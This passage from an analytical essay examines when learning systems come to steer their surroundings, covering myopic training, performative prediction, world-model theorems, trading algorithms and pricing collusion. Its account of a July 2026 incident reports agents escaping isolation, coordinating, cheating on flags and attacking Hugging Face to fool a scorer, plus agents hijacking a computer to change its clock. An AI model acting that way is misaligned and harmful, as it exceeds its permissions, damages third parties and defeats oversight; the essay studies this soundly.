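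A variation on the loan experiment shows why the overseer must not rely on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval with a score from a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which read each rewritten application and made a decision. The system still optimized only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because its score now depended on the copy's decision. The recommender that predicts session length has the same weakness, since its one-step score depends on the consequences of its action.

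Wide effects can also result from the overseer's forecasts. If an overseer approved polarizing posts because she expected them to raise next month's engagement, the system would learn to choose them. A retrained system would stop choosing them only if she learned that they no longer raised engagement, so the system and the overseer would be steering together. The advantage is that the system would learn only long-term strategies that made sense to her.

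But the system also misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts until after the game, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try better monitoring before using MONA on the systems of the time. They presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

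## When the wider world enters a system's model

A one-step horizon, a path-specific objective and MONA all change how a system's actions are scored, but its behavior also depends on what it has learned about its surroundings. A selling algorithm with no data on other traders can't plan around their reactions, while one with a detailed model of them might. Somewhere between these two cases is the crossing point, where influence on the wider world begins to help determine which action a system selects. This point is harder to locate than its definition suggests.

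### Five stages of entry

Suppose that a navigation app sends thousands of drivers across a city, and that its score is how soon they arrive. Many of the routes use the same bridge. Traffic can play five different parts in the app's choices:

| Stage | What the app does | What tells it from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Picks the shortest route, whatever the traffic | |
| Input | Reads the current speed on the bridge and avoids the bridge when it is slow | Changing only the reading changes the route |
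| Modeled influence | Also predicts how much its own drivers will slow the bridge, but ignores the prediction when choosing routes | Its forecast for the bridge changes with the number of drivers it plans to send |
| Cost | Sends fewer drivers to the bridge because they would slow it | If its drivers no longer slowed the bridge, it would send more |
| Means | Sends some drivers down a side street because a queue there triggers a longer green light for everyone behind them | If the light stayed green anyway, it would stop sending them |

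The app starts to steer when it goes from modeling its influence on traffic to weighing that influence when it compares possible actions. Until then, any traffic jams it causes are side effects. Once it counts jams against an action, it steers in the limited sense that it tries to avoid them, like the selling algorithms that hold back shares to protect the price. It aims to cause a queue only when it uses the queue as a means.

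The easiest of these tests is the one for an input, which an engineer can run by editing one number. Testing for a cost or a means requires changing how the world responds and, if the app's policy is fixed, retraining the app. Modeled influence is the hardest to detect because it changes none of the system's choices, so a researcher has to look inside the system or give it a new goal for which the prediction matters.

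A system doesn't have to go through the stages in order. In Case A, the effect on opinions already works as a means, even though the ranker may represent only click probabilities. Researchers therefore need separate evidence about what a system represents and about what its choices respond to.

### What a probe can find

Researchers often use a *probe* to look for a variable inside a neural network. They record the network's internal activity on many inputs, then train a second, usually simple model to predict the variable from that activity. If a probe could predict users' politics from a ranker's internal activity, the ranker would contain information about politics, but it might not use it. Politics and click histories are correlated, so a network that processes click histories may also carry information about politics. Richens, Abel and colleagues also warn in *General agents contain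 world models* (2025) that when researchers train a probe on labeled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two combined.

Editing the internal activity gives stronger evidence. If a researcher changes it to represent a conservative user instead of a liberal one, and the ranking changes to match, the ranker uses the user's politics as an input. To show that the ranker also models its own influence, the researcher would have to find a prediction of what the user will believe after each post. To show that the ranker had reached the crossing point, they would have to edit that prediction and see the ranker pick a different post. Failing to find such a prediction proves little, since the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

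### Forecasts that change their targets

Forecasting is a simpler setting for studying the crossing point. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when someone uses the model with those settings. D(θ) therefore describes the model's causal effect on its surroundings. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its *performative risk* is

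PR(θ) = E( ℓ(z; θ) ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice in this formula because they determine both the prediction and the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it produces. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

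Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. If this process settles, the result is a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will settle if the loss is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data.

A small example shows how far apart stability and optimality can be. A forecaster publishes a number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The target averages 0 whatever the forecast, but its variance is 1 − θ, so a higher forecast calms it. The expected loss is θ² + (1 − θ), where θ² comes from missing the average and 1 − θ is the target's own variance:

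| Forecast θ | Loss from missing the average | Target's variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Retraining treats the data as given. The data average 0 whatever the forecast, so the best forecast for them is 0. Retraining reaches 0 in one round and stays there, with a loss of 1. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence picks 0.5 instead to make the target less variable, which lowers the loss to 0.75 even though the forecast is further from the average.

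Both forecasters consider only one forecast at a time. In the prediction test by Krueger and colleagues, the calming effect came a round later, so myopic training could hide the incentive. Here the effect comes in the same round, so shortening the horizon doesn't help. The optimal forecaster also passes the intention test, because it would go back to forecasting 0 if the variance were 0.5 no matter what it published.

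The retrained forecast matches the average exactly, but no forecast in the table has a higher loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes predictions that match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in them. Checking a forecaster's accuracy on its own data therefore won't show how much it could gain by changing its target.

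Two methods could arrive at 0.5. In the first, proposed by Miller and colleagues, the learner estimates how its settings change the data, then picks the settings that look best under that estimate. This learner has a model of its own influence. In the second, engineers publish each forecast in the table for a month and keep the one with the lowest loss. They would choose 0.5 without anyone understanding why it worked, and a search inside the forecaster would find no sign of the crossing. Miller and colleagues note that such trial and error can find optimal models but is usually slow.

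### A line that may not look like one

The forecaster can also cross gradually. Suppose it gives its own influence a weight w, from 0 if it ignores the influence to 1 if it counts it fully. It then minimizes θ² + w(1 − θ), which gives a forecast of w/2. As w rises from 0 to 1, the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 0.5. The crossing point is at w = 0, with no jump there. If the forecaster could publish only 0 or 0.5, it would publish 0 until w passed 0.5 and then switch. Someone watching its choices would see a sharp change and place the crossing at w = 0.5 instead of w = 0.

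A forecaster that exploits its influence on the outcome is even harder to spot when that influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. This exaggeration makes the coin slightly more predictable and lowers the expected squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000. An observer could easily mistake it for an ordinary error. To check, they could fix the coin's bias at 72.5% and retrain both forecasters. The one that had been exaggerating would drop to 72.5%, because exaggerating would no longer reduce its expected error.

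*Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning, which is fitting the data as they are, from steering, which is moving the population toward data that the firm prefers. A firm can gain from steering only if enough people respond to its predictions. Steering can also make learning harder. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

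### What multi-step goals require

A forecaster can model its own influence with a single number. Richens and colleagues ask when a system must have learned a model of its surroundings as a whole. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a series of subgoals to reach in order. A goal's *depth* is its number of subgoals. The agent can make mistakes, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Their world model is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

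They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out each of these probabilities with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot succeeds nearly as often as possible, its first move indicates which option is more likely to work. An analyst can narrow down the underlying probabilities by varying the options.

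The guarantee is strong only for deep goals. If an event has probability 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.01 at depth 5,001 and at most 0.1 at depth 51. At depth 3 the limit is 0.5, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. At depth 51, the estimate for an event with probability 0.01 can be off by about 0.02, so a perfect agent's policy might be consistent with the event being impossible or three times as likely. A capable agent could therefore lack any useful estimate of how likely a rare but disastrous side effect is.

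The proof assumes that the agent observes everything about a fixed environment with finitely many states. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their surroundings and to those that handle a narrower range of goals.

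By contrast, some agents have only immediate goals, which they must reach right after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for all such goals, nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its policy. For example, a next-click ranker only has to pick the post with the highest chance of a click, and its choice between two posts is the same whether their chances are 0.7 and 0.5 or 0.07 and 0.05.

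The second theorem proves that myopic systems can do their job perfectly without a world model, but they may still have one. An engineer could build a next-click ranker around a detailed model of its users, for example. The first theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, so it doesn't cover some systems with long horizons, such as a feed that maximizes a single 60-day measure of engagement.

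Even when the first theorem applies, the world model it establishes covers only the environment in which the agent can pursue goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that a world model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. A robot that can do any job in a warehouse may have no model of the city outside. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem can therefore establish modeled influence, but not that the agent has reached the crossing point.

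### Short tasks for a system that already knows the world

A general-purpose language model's training covers companies, websites, computer networks and the ways people grade tests, so the model doesn't have to learn about them from the task it is given. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without new data about that objective. Even in a one-minute task, a language model can therefore use knowledge it acquired for other purposes. The theorem about immediate goals offers little reassurance here, because a system doing a short task can also handle long ones.

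The change can also happen much faster in a language model than in the ranker in Case A, which adapts only when someone retrains it. A language model can go from ignoring an outside system to using it within a single run, once its reasoning connects that system with the task.

OpenAI found examples of this while investigating an incident in July 2026. Its technical report, published that August, describes the training of *agents*, which are models that perform tasks by taking actions on a computer. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but couldn't open them without internet access. It tried and failed to get online through an internal software service. Another had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the computer and used it to change the time. OpenAI reports that training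 rewarded some behavior of this kind, and that it became more common during one training run.

The tasks were small, and neither required tampering with the surrounding computer systems. The agents seem to have turned to those systems only because the ordinary method was blocked. If the website had included a time setting, the second agent would presumably have used it.

### The July 2026 incident

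OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into test software, then retrieve a hidden string called a flag to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately on isolated computers, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26, describe the incident. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

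Each task was bounded, with one program, one flag and a limited budget, but many agents ran for several days. The incident is therefore poor evidence about systems that optimize a single step, though it is better evidence about how a narrow task can come to involve unrelated parts of the world.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to fool this check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer or information about it, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials.

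The agents thus mostly reasoned about Hugging Face as a means to an end. One agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorized and that the company was unrelated to the task, then continued: "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." METR found that agents often recognized the attack as out of scope, but that this rarely stopped them.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores. Two of the formal tests therefore give different results. In a diagram of how OpenAI actually scored the tasks, access to Hugging Face adds nothing for an agent that already has the flag, so there is no instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention uses a diagram based on the agents' own reasoning, in which a path leads from Hugging Face through knowledge of the scorer to a passing score. An analyst who had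 only the diagram of the actual scoring would have seen no reason for the attack.

Giving the agents reliable information about the scorer and seeing whether they left Hugging Face alone would settle whether access was a means, but nobody has run that experiment. In one episode that comes close, an agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in its task. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, as one would expect if it had wanted access only as a means. But its record ends shortly afterward, and METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

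Other agents fit the description less well. METR found that many had no clear account of how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the others. These agents treated outside systems as a means to a goal they had picked up from other agents.

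The evidence also has weaknesses. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its actions. METR relied heavily on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. It found errors in the model's work and didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR couldn't run new experiments on the other, an internal research model responsible for most of the activity.

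The conditions under which agents turned to outside systems are easier to measure. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and this group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the exchange. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. These changes didn't remove anything the model had learned about the world. A tester who gave it only solvable tasks, under the product's instructions, could easily have concluded that outside systems played no part in its choices.

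## What trading algorithms show

Markets are a good place to apply the formal tests. Exchanges record every order, an order's effect on the price often appears within minutes, and when something goes badly wrong, regulators publish what the algorithm's owners had programmed it to do.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indices were already down about 4% on the day when they fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. That September, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They found that at 2:32 p.m. a large investor had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index.

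The investor's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier used a mix of human traders and algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Price wasn't one of the algorithm's inputs, so the falling price doesn't explain anything the algorithm did. At any given volume, it would have sold as many contracts if its sales hadn't moved the price. The fall also hurt the investor, who got less for the contracts sold near the bottom.

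Volume is more complicated, because the selling algorithm both reacted to it and helped create it. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They soon passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster.

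A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other traders normally exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each minute the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. If the buyers keep what they buy, the algorithm settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract it sells changes hands five more times within the minute, it settles at about 1,960. If each changes hands eleven more times, the algorithm's selling adds so much volume that its pace rises every minute until the order is complete. The algorithm follows the same rule in all three cases, and it can't take its influence on volume into account because it has no model of that influence.

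The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's safeguards halted trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. A short pause should help if no algorithm was steering toward a lower price, but it might also have interrupted one that was.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, later studied records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell, so their algorithms probably didn't switch to trying to push the market down. But the records don't include the algorithms' objectives, and an algorithm that tried to profit from moving prices every day would also have shown no change.

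At least one person was trying to move the price on the day of the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, used a program that placed large sell orders and kept moving them away from the market price so that they would rarely be filled. The orders were useful to him only because they made other traders expect lower prices. He turned the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and how much it contributed is disputed. The crash may therefore have involved both kinds of influence, one from a manipulator who wanted the price lower and the other from a much larger seller whose algorithm ignored the price.

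### Knight Capital

The algorithm in the Flash Crash did what its owner had told it to do, but the order router at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent orders the firm did not want. On 1 August 2012, it sent millions of them in about 45 minutes, and the loss of more than $460 million nearly destroyed the firm.

The SEC explained the fault in an October 2013 order. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before that morning, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. The old function no longer received the message that a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders. The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of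 those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight's router kept buying some stocks no matter how much their prices rose, but it wasn't adapting to the results. It had no score to improve and didn't compare one action with another, and it would have sent the same orders if they had made Knight money. Someone watching only the orders could still have mistaken it for a determined buyer.

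While trying to stop the trading, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. The system appeared to resist correction, and getting around an obstacle is usually good evidence of steering, but here the staff's attempted repair had spread the fault.

Knight's failure and the Flash Crash called for different fixes from regulators. Knight needed better checks on its software, but checking the E-mini seller's software against its instructions would have found no fault.

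### Selling with one's own impact in mind

Many execution algorithms do take their effect on prices into account. The standard method comes from *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000), by Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss. They consider a trader who must sell X shares by time T. Each sale has a passing effect, which lowers the price the trader gets for that slice, and a lasting effect, which lowers the price for everyone afterwards. The trader chooses the schedule that minimizes

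expected cost + λ × variance of cost,

where λ is how much the trader dislikes risk. If both effects are proportional to the rate of selling and the slices are small, the number of shares left at time t is

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η).

Here σ is the volatility of the price, η is the strength of the passing effect, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which makes the trader sell quickly at first and more slowly later. A trader who is indifferent to risk sells at a constant rate. If κT is 2, the trader has 32% of the shares left at the halfway point. Doubling η raises that to 40%, because selling quickly becomes more expensive.

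The schedule therefore depends on the passing effect, which the algorithm tries to keep small. The lasting effect doesn't influence the schedule, because it costs the same however the algorithm divides the order. Suppose that every 1,000 shares sold lower the price permanently by 1 cent. An order for 100,000 shares then lowers it by $1. The first shares sell near the old price and the last near the new one, so the loss averages 50 cents a share. In general, the lasting effect costs ½γX², which depends only on the effect's strength, γ, and the number of shares sold, X.

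The lasting fall in price is the effect that reaches other people. The algorithm's model includes it, and it costs the trader money, but doubling γ, which sets its size, wouldn't change the schedule. Every schedule that completes the order also lowers the final price by the same amount, so by Ward and colleagues' result about unavoidable outcomes, the algorithm can't intend the final price. Whoever decided to sell 100,000 shares could have prevented the fall by selling fewer, but the algorithm doesn't choose how many shares to sell.

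This separation depends on each trade moving the price in proportion to its size. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl, 2004) shows that otherwise a trader may be able to profit from the lasting effect. Suppose a trade of *n* lots permanently moves the price by √*n* dollars. Buying nine lots one at a time raises the price by a total of $9, and the buyer pays an average of $5 above the starting price. Selling all nine at once then lowers the price by only $3, so the buyer gets $6 above the starting price and makes $1 per lot. If the sale had lowered the price by $9, the buyer would have lost $5 per lot.

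Without any change to the optimizer, an algorithm that maximizes trading profit will limit its impact on prices in one market, where that impact is a cost, and use it to make money in the other. Someone who approved the algorithm after tests in the first market would have seen it avoid disturbing prices.

### Pricing algorithms that punish

In a market with several learning systems, each can also influence what the others do next. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by simulating two sellers of similar products, each run by a Q-learner, a system that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In every round, each seller saw the previous round's prices and chose one of 15 prices. Its only reward was its own profit, and it gave each future round's profit 95% of the weight of the round before. The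 sellers couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price. Their profits were usually 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices alone could have meant that the sellers had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price. Both then returned to high prices over the next several rounds, and in most cases the seller that had cut first ended up worse off.

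The future has to matter for this kind of threat to work. Suppose that a seller earns 10 per round while both keep prices high. By undercutting its rival it can earn 15 once, but after that both compete and it earns 6 per round. If δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, keeping the price high is better when

10 / (1 − δ) > 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is more than 5/9. At 0.95, staying high is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 129. At 0.5, undercutting wins by 21 to 20. The punishments in the experiment were milder, because they ended after a few rounds, but Calvano and colleagues found the same tendency. As they lowered δ, the extra profit shrank, and little remained once the sellers gave the future a low weight.

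The high prices are the clearest case so far of learned steering toward what someone else will do. The seller gives up an immediate gain because of how its rival would react. It would have had no reason to hold back if it had trained against a rival that never reacted. A short horizon mostly removed the behavior, as expected when the reward for restraint comes later. But a short horizon can't be relied on completely, since a few of the Q-learners that Krueger and colleagues trained with no weight on the future cooperated anyway.

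It is less clear how much this implies for real markets. The sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and at one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might not behave like the real one. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models needed no such training and reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers found that the models' aim of avoiding a price war was part of the reason for the high prices.

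Some field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. The rise took about a year to emerge, which fits gradual learning. However, the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and they couldn't make a station cut its price to see whether its rival punished it. Their results are consistent with learned threats but don't establish them.

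### Two reasons for trading less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that similar results in a financial market can have two different causes. They simulated a market in which several Q-learners each know something about an asset's true value, while other traders trade at random. A Q-learner profits by buying the asset when its price is below that value, but heavy buying moves the price toward the value and leaves less profit for everyone. The Q-learners would all earn more if they all traded less, but each has an incentive to trade more.

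The learners traded less than competitors would and made higher profits. When there was little random trading, they sustained this restraint through threats. A large price move was a sign that someone had traded too heavily, and the others then traded heavily for a while. When there was a lot of random trading, the learners could infer little from a price move about what the others had done, so threats couldn't work. They still held back because of a bias in how they learned.

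The bias arises because a learner stops testing an action once it looks bad. Suppose trading heavily earns 3 on average and trading lightly earns a steady 2. After each round, the learner's new estimate for the action it took is 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest result. If the estimate for heavy trading is 3 and an unlucky round yields −9, the new estimate is 1.8. That is below 2, so the learner switches to light trading and may never find out that it was just unlucky. An equally lucky round, yielding 15, raises the estimate to 4.2, but the learner then keeps trading heavily, and later results bring the estimate back down. The effect of bad luck can therefore be permanent, unlike that of good luck, and it is greatest for heavy trading because its results vary more.

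Both mechanisms make prices less informative, and an investigator who saw only profits and trades might be unable to tell which was at work. Only the learners that use threats limit their trading because of how the others would react. If the others could no longer react, those learners would gain by trading more, while the biased ones would trade as before. An experimenter could tell them apart as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing one learner to trade heavily and checking whether the others punish it.

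The threats and the bias also call for different remedies. Giving less weight to future profit should weaken the threats but wouldn't necessarily correct the bias. Making the learners retry actions that once went badly should do that, though the threats could remain. Even a regulator who cared only about the quality of prices would therefore have to find out why the learners were holding back before deciding what to change.

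### A learner that discovers manipulation

In *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta asked whether an algorithm could learn to manipulate a market when its builder didn't intend it to. He trained a trading strategy in an artificial market of simulated traders. He used a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate strategies, keeps the ones that earn the most and produces new candidates by combining and randomly altering them. The strategy's trades could move the price, and the simulated traders reacted to prices. The resulting strategy made its money by manipulating the market.

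The selection step was the main cause of the result here, as it was in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with populations of learners. If trades in the simulation had not affected prices, manipulative strategies would have lost their advantage and the search would have kept others.

The set-up made manipulation much easier to discover than it would be in practice. The learner could try its strategies repeatedly on the same artificial market without losing real money when they failed or attracting a regulator's attention. Real traders might also learn to stop reacting to the manipulation. The experiment is evidence that pursuing profit is enough to select for manipulation where manipulation is profitable, but it doesn't show how often that would be the case in a real market.

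Firms often test trading strategies on records of past prices, which don't change in response to the strategy's orders. A strategy trained only on such records can't learn that its orders move prices, but one trained in a realistic simulation or in the market itself can. Making a simulation more realistic could therefore reduce accidental disruption while also making it possible for the strategy to learn manipulation.

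### The Bank of England's warning

*Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), a report by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considers a future in which advanced trading models act with more autonomy. Such models might learn that they make more money during periods of market stress and so "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". They might also learn to collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it.

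The Bank of England presents this as a hypothetical scenario. It found at the time that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Trading firms and hedge funds mostly used AI to predict prices, within systems that followed fixed rules and kept a person involved. Neural networks that trade on their own need far more good data than many markets can supply, and they can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they trained on.

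Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave an earlier version of the warning in *Engaging with the machine* (2024). She suggested that a model trained to make money could learn the value of amplifying a shock that had already begun. In the 2025 version, the model would help to cause the shock.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trading model earns 1 on a normal day and 20 on a day of market stress. Stress occurs on 5% of days, so its average profit is 1.95. If it sells in a way that costs it 1, the chance of stress rises to 15% and its average profit rises to 2.85, so it sells. If selling did not affect the chance of stress, it would lower the average profit to 0.95, and the model would not sell. If stress were going to occur on 15% of days anyway, the model would earn 3.85 without selling. The model therefore sells in order to cause stress, which meets the conditions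 for steering.

Earning money in a crisis is much weaker evidence, since a model can do that by predicting the crisis or by happening to hold the right assets. A model that counts profits only over the next few minutes could learn to worsen a fall in prices that is under way, but making a crisis next month more likely would not raise the profits it counts. A fund that moved money each year to its most profitable models could still select for models that make crises more likely, if those models profited more from the crises than the fund's other models did.

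The Bank of England also worries that, even when no model aims at stress, firms using similar models or data may buy the same assets and then all try to sell them at once. The Bank calls firms "outcome agnostic" from the system's point of view when they lack the information or the incentive to consider their combined effect. That describes the seller in the Flash Crash well. According to the Bank, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) explores a related trade-off, in which a market of autonomous AI traders absorbs information better than one of human traders but withstands shocks less well.

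### What the authorities found in 2026

Most of the evidence that authorities gathered in 2026 concerns how widely firms use AI. On 1 April, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had apparently not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee had just asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). At the end of June, Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026).

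Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they don't show how many agents trade. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that only 105 firms answered in full and that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector.

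The experiments had barely begun. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. *Project Logos* (2026) lists the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners and describes the project as ongoing. A summary sheet for the project includes plans to compare the language models with simple rule-following agents, look for the causes of correlated behavior and study how the agents amplify stress. The comparison is important because simple rules alone can produce a crash. If language models crash the simulated market no more often than the rule-following agents do, their ability to reason about other traders may add little to the danger.

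These experiments focus on herding, in which agents respond alike and so reinforce one another. Evidence of herding would not confirm that a model causes stress for profit. To test that, researchers would have to change what the agents earn during stress, or remove the agents' influence on stress, and see whether they traded differently. Breeden suggested something similar in 2024, using stress tests to find the parts of a model's objective that might lead it to amplify shocks. In her April letter, she wrote that the simulation work could also explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. By June, she was also considering "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. Like the five-second pause in 2010, such a switch could halt a cascade, but a model that profited from stress would still have an incentive to start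 another.

The warnings became more frequent in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets. Both described what such systems could do. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups, but in connection with cyber and operational risks, not trading.

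Field evidence about trading may come from incident reports. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A firm's report could describe the orders its model placed and what happened to prices. To find out whether the model placed those orders for their effect on prices, the regulator would also need to know how the firm had trained it, and would have to retrain it in a simulated market where the same orders did not affect prices.

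## What recommendation systems and chatbots show

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feed algorithms steer people. He claimed that an algorithm trained to get clicks learns to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the algorithm pushes users toward extremes. Computing's *Social media* reports that he also said in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms already control what people take in more successfully than any dictator in history.

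The claim has three parts: that feeds change people, that changing people would raise the algorithm's score, and that the algorithm chooses posts for that reason. The first two could be true even if the algorithm never chose a post because of how it would change people.

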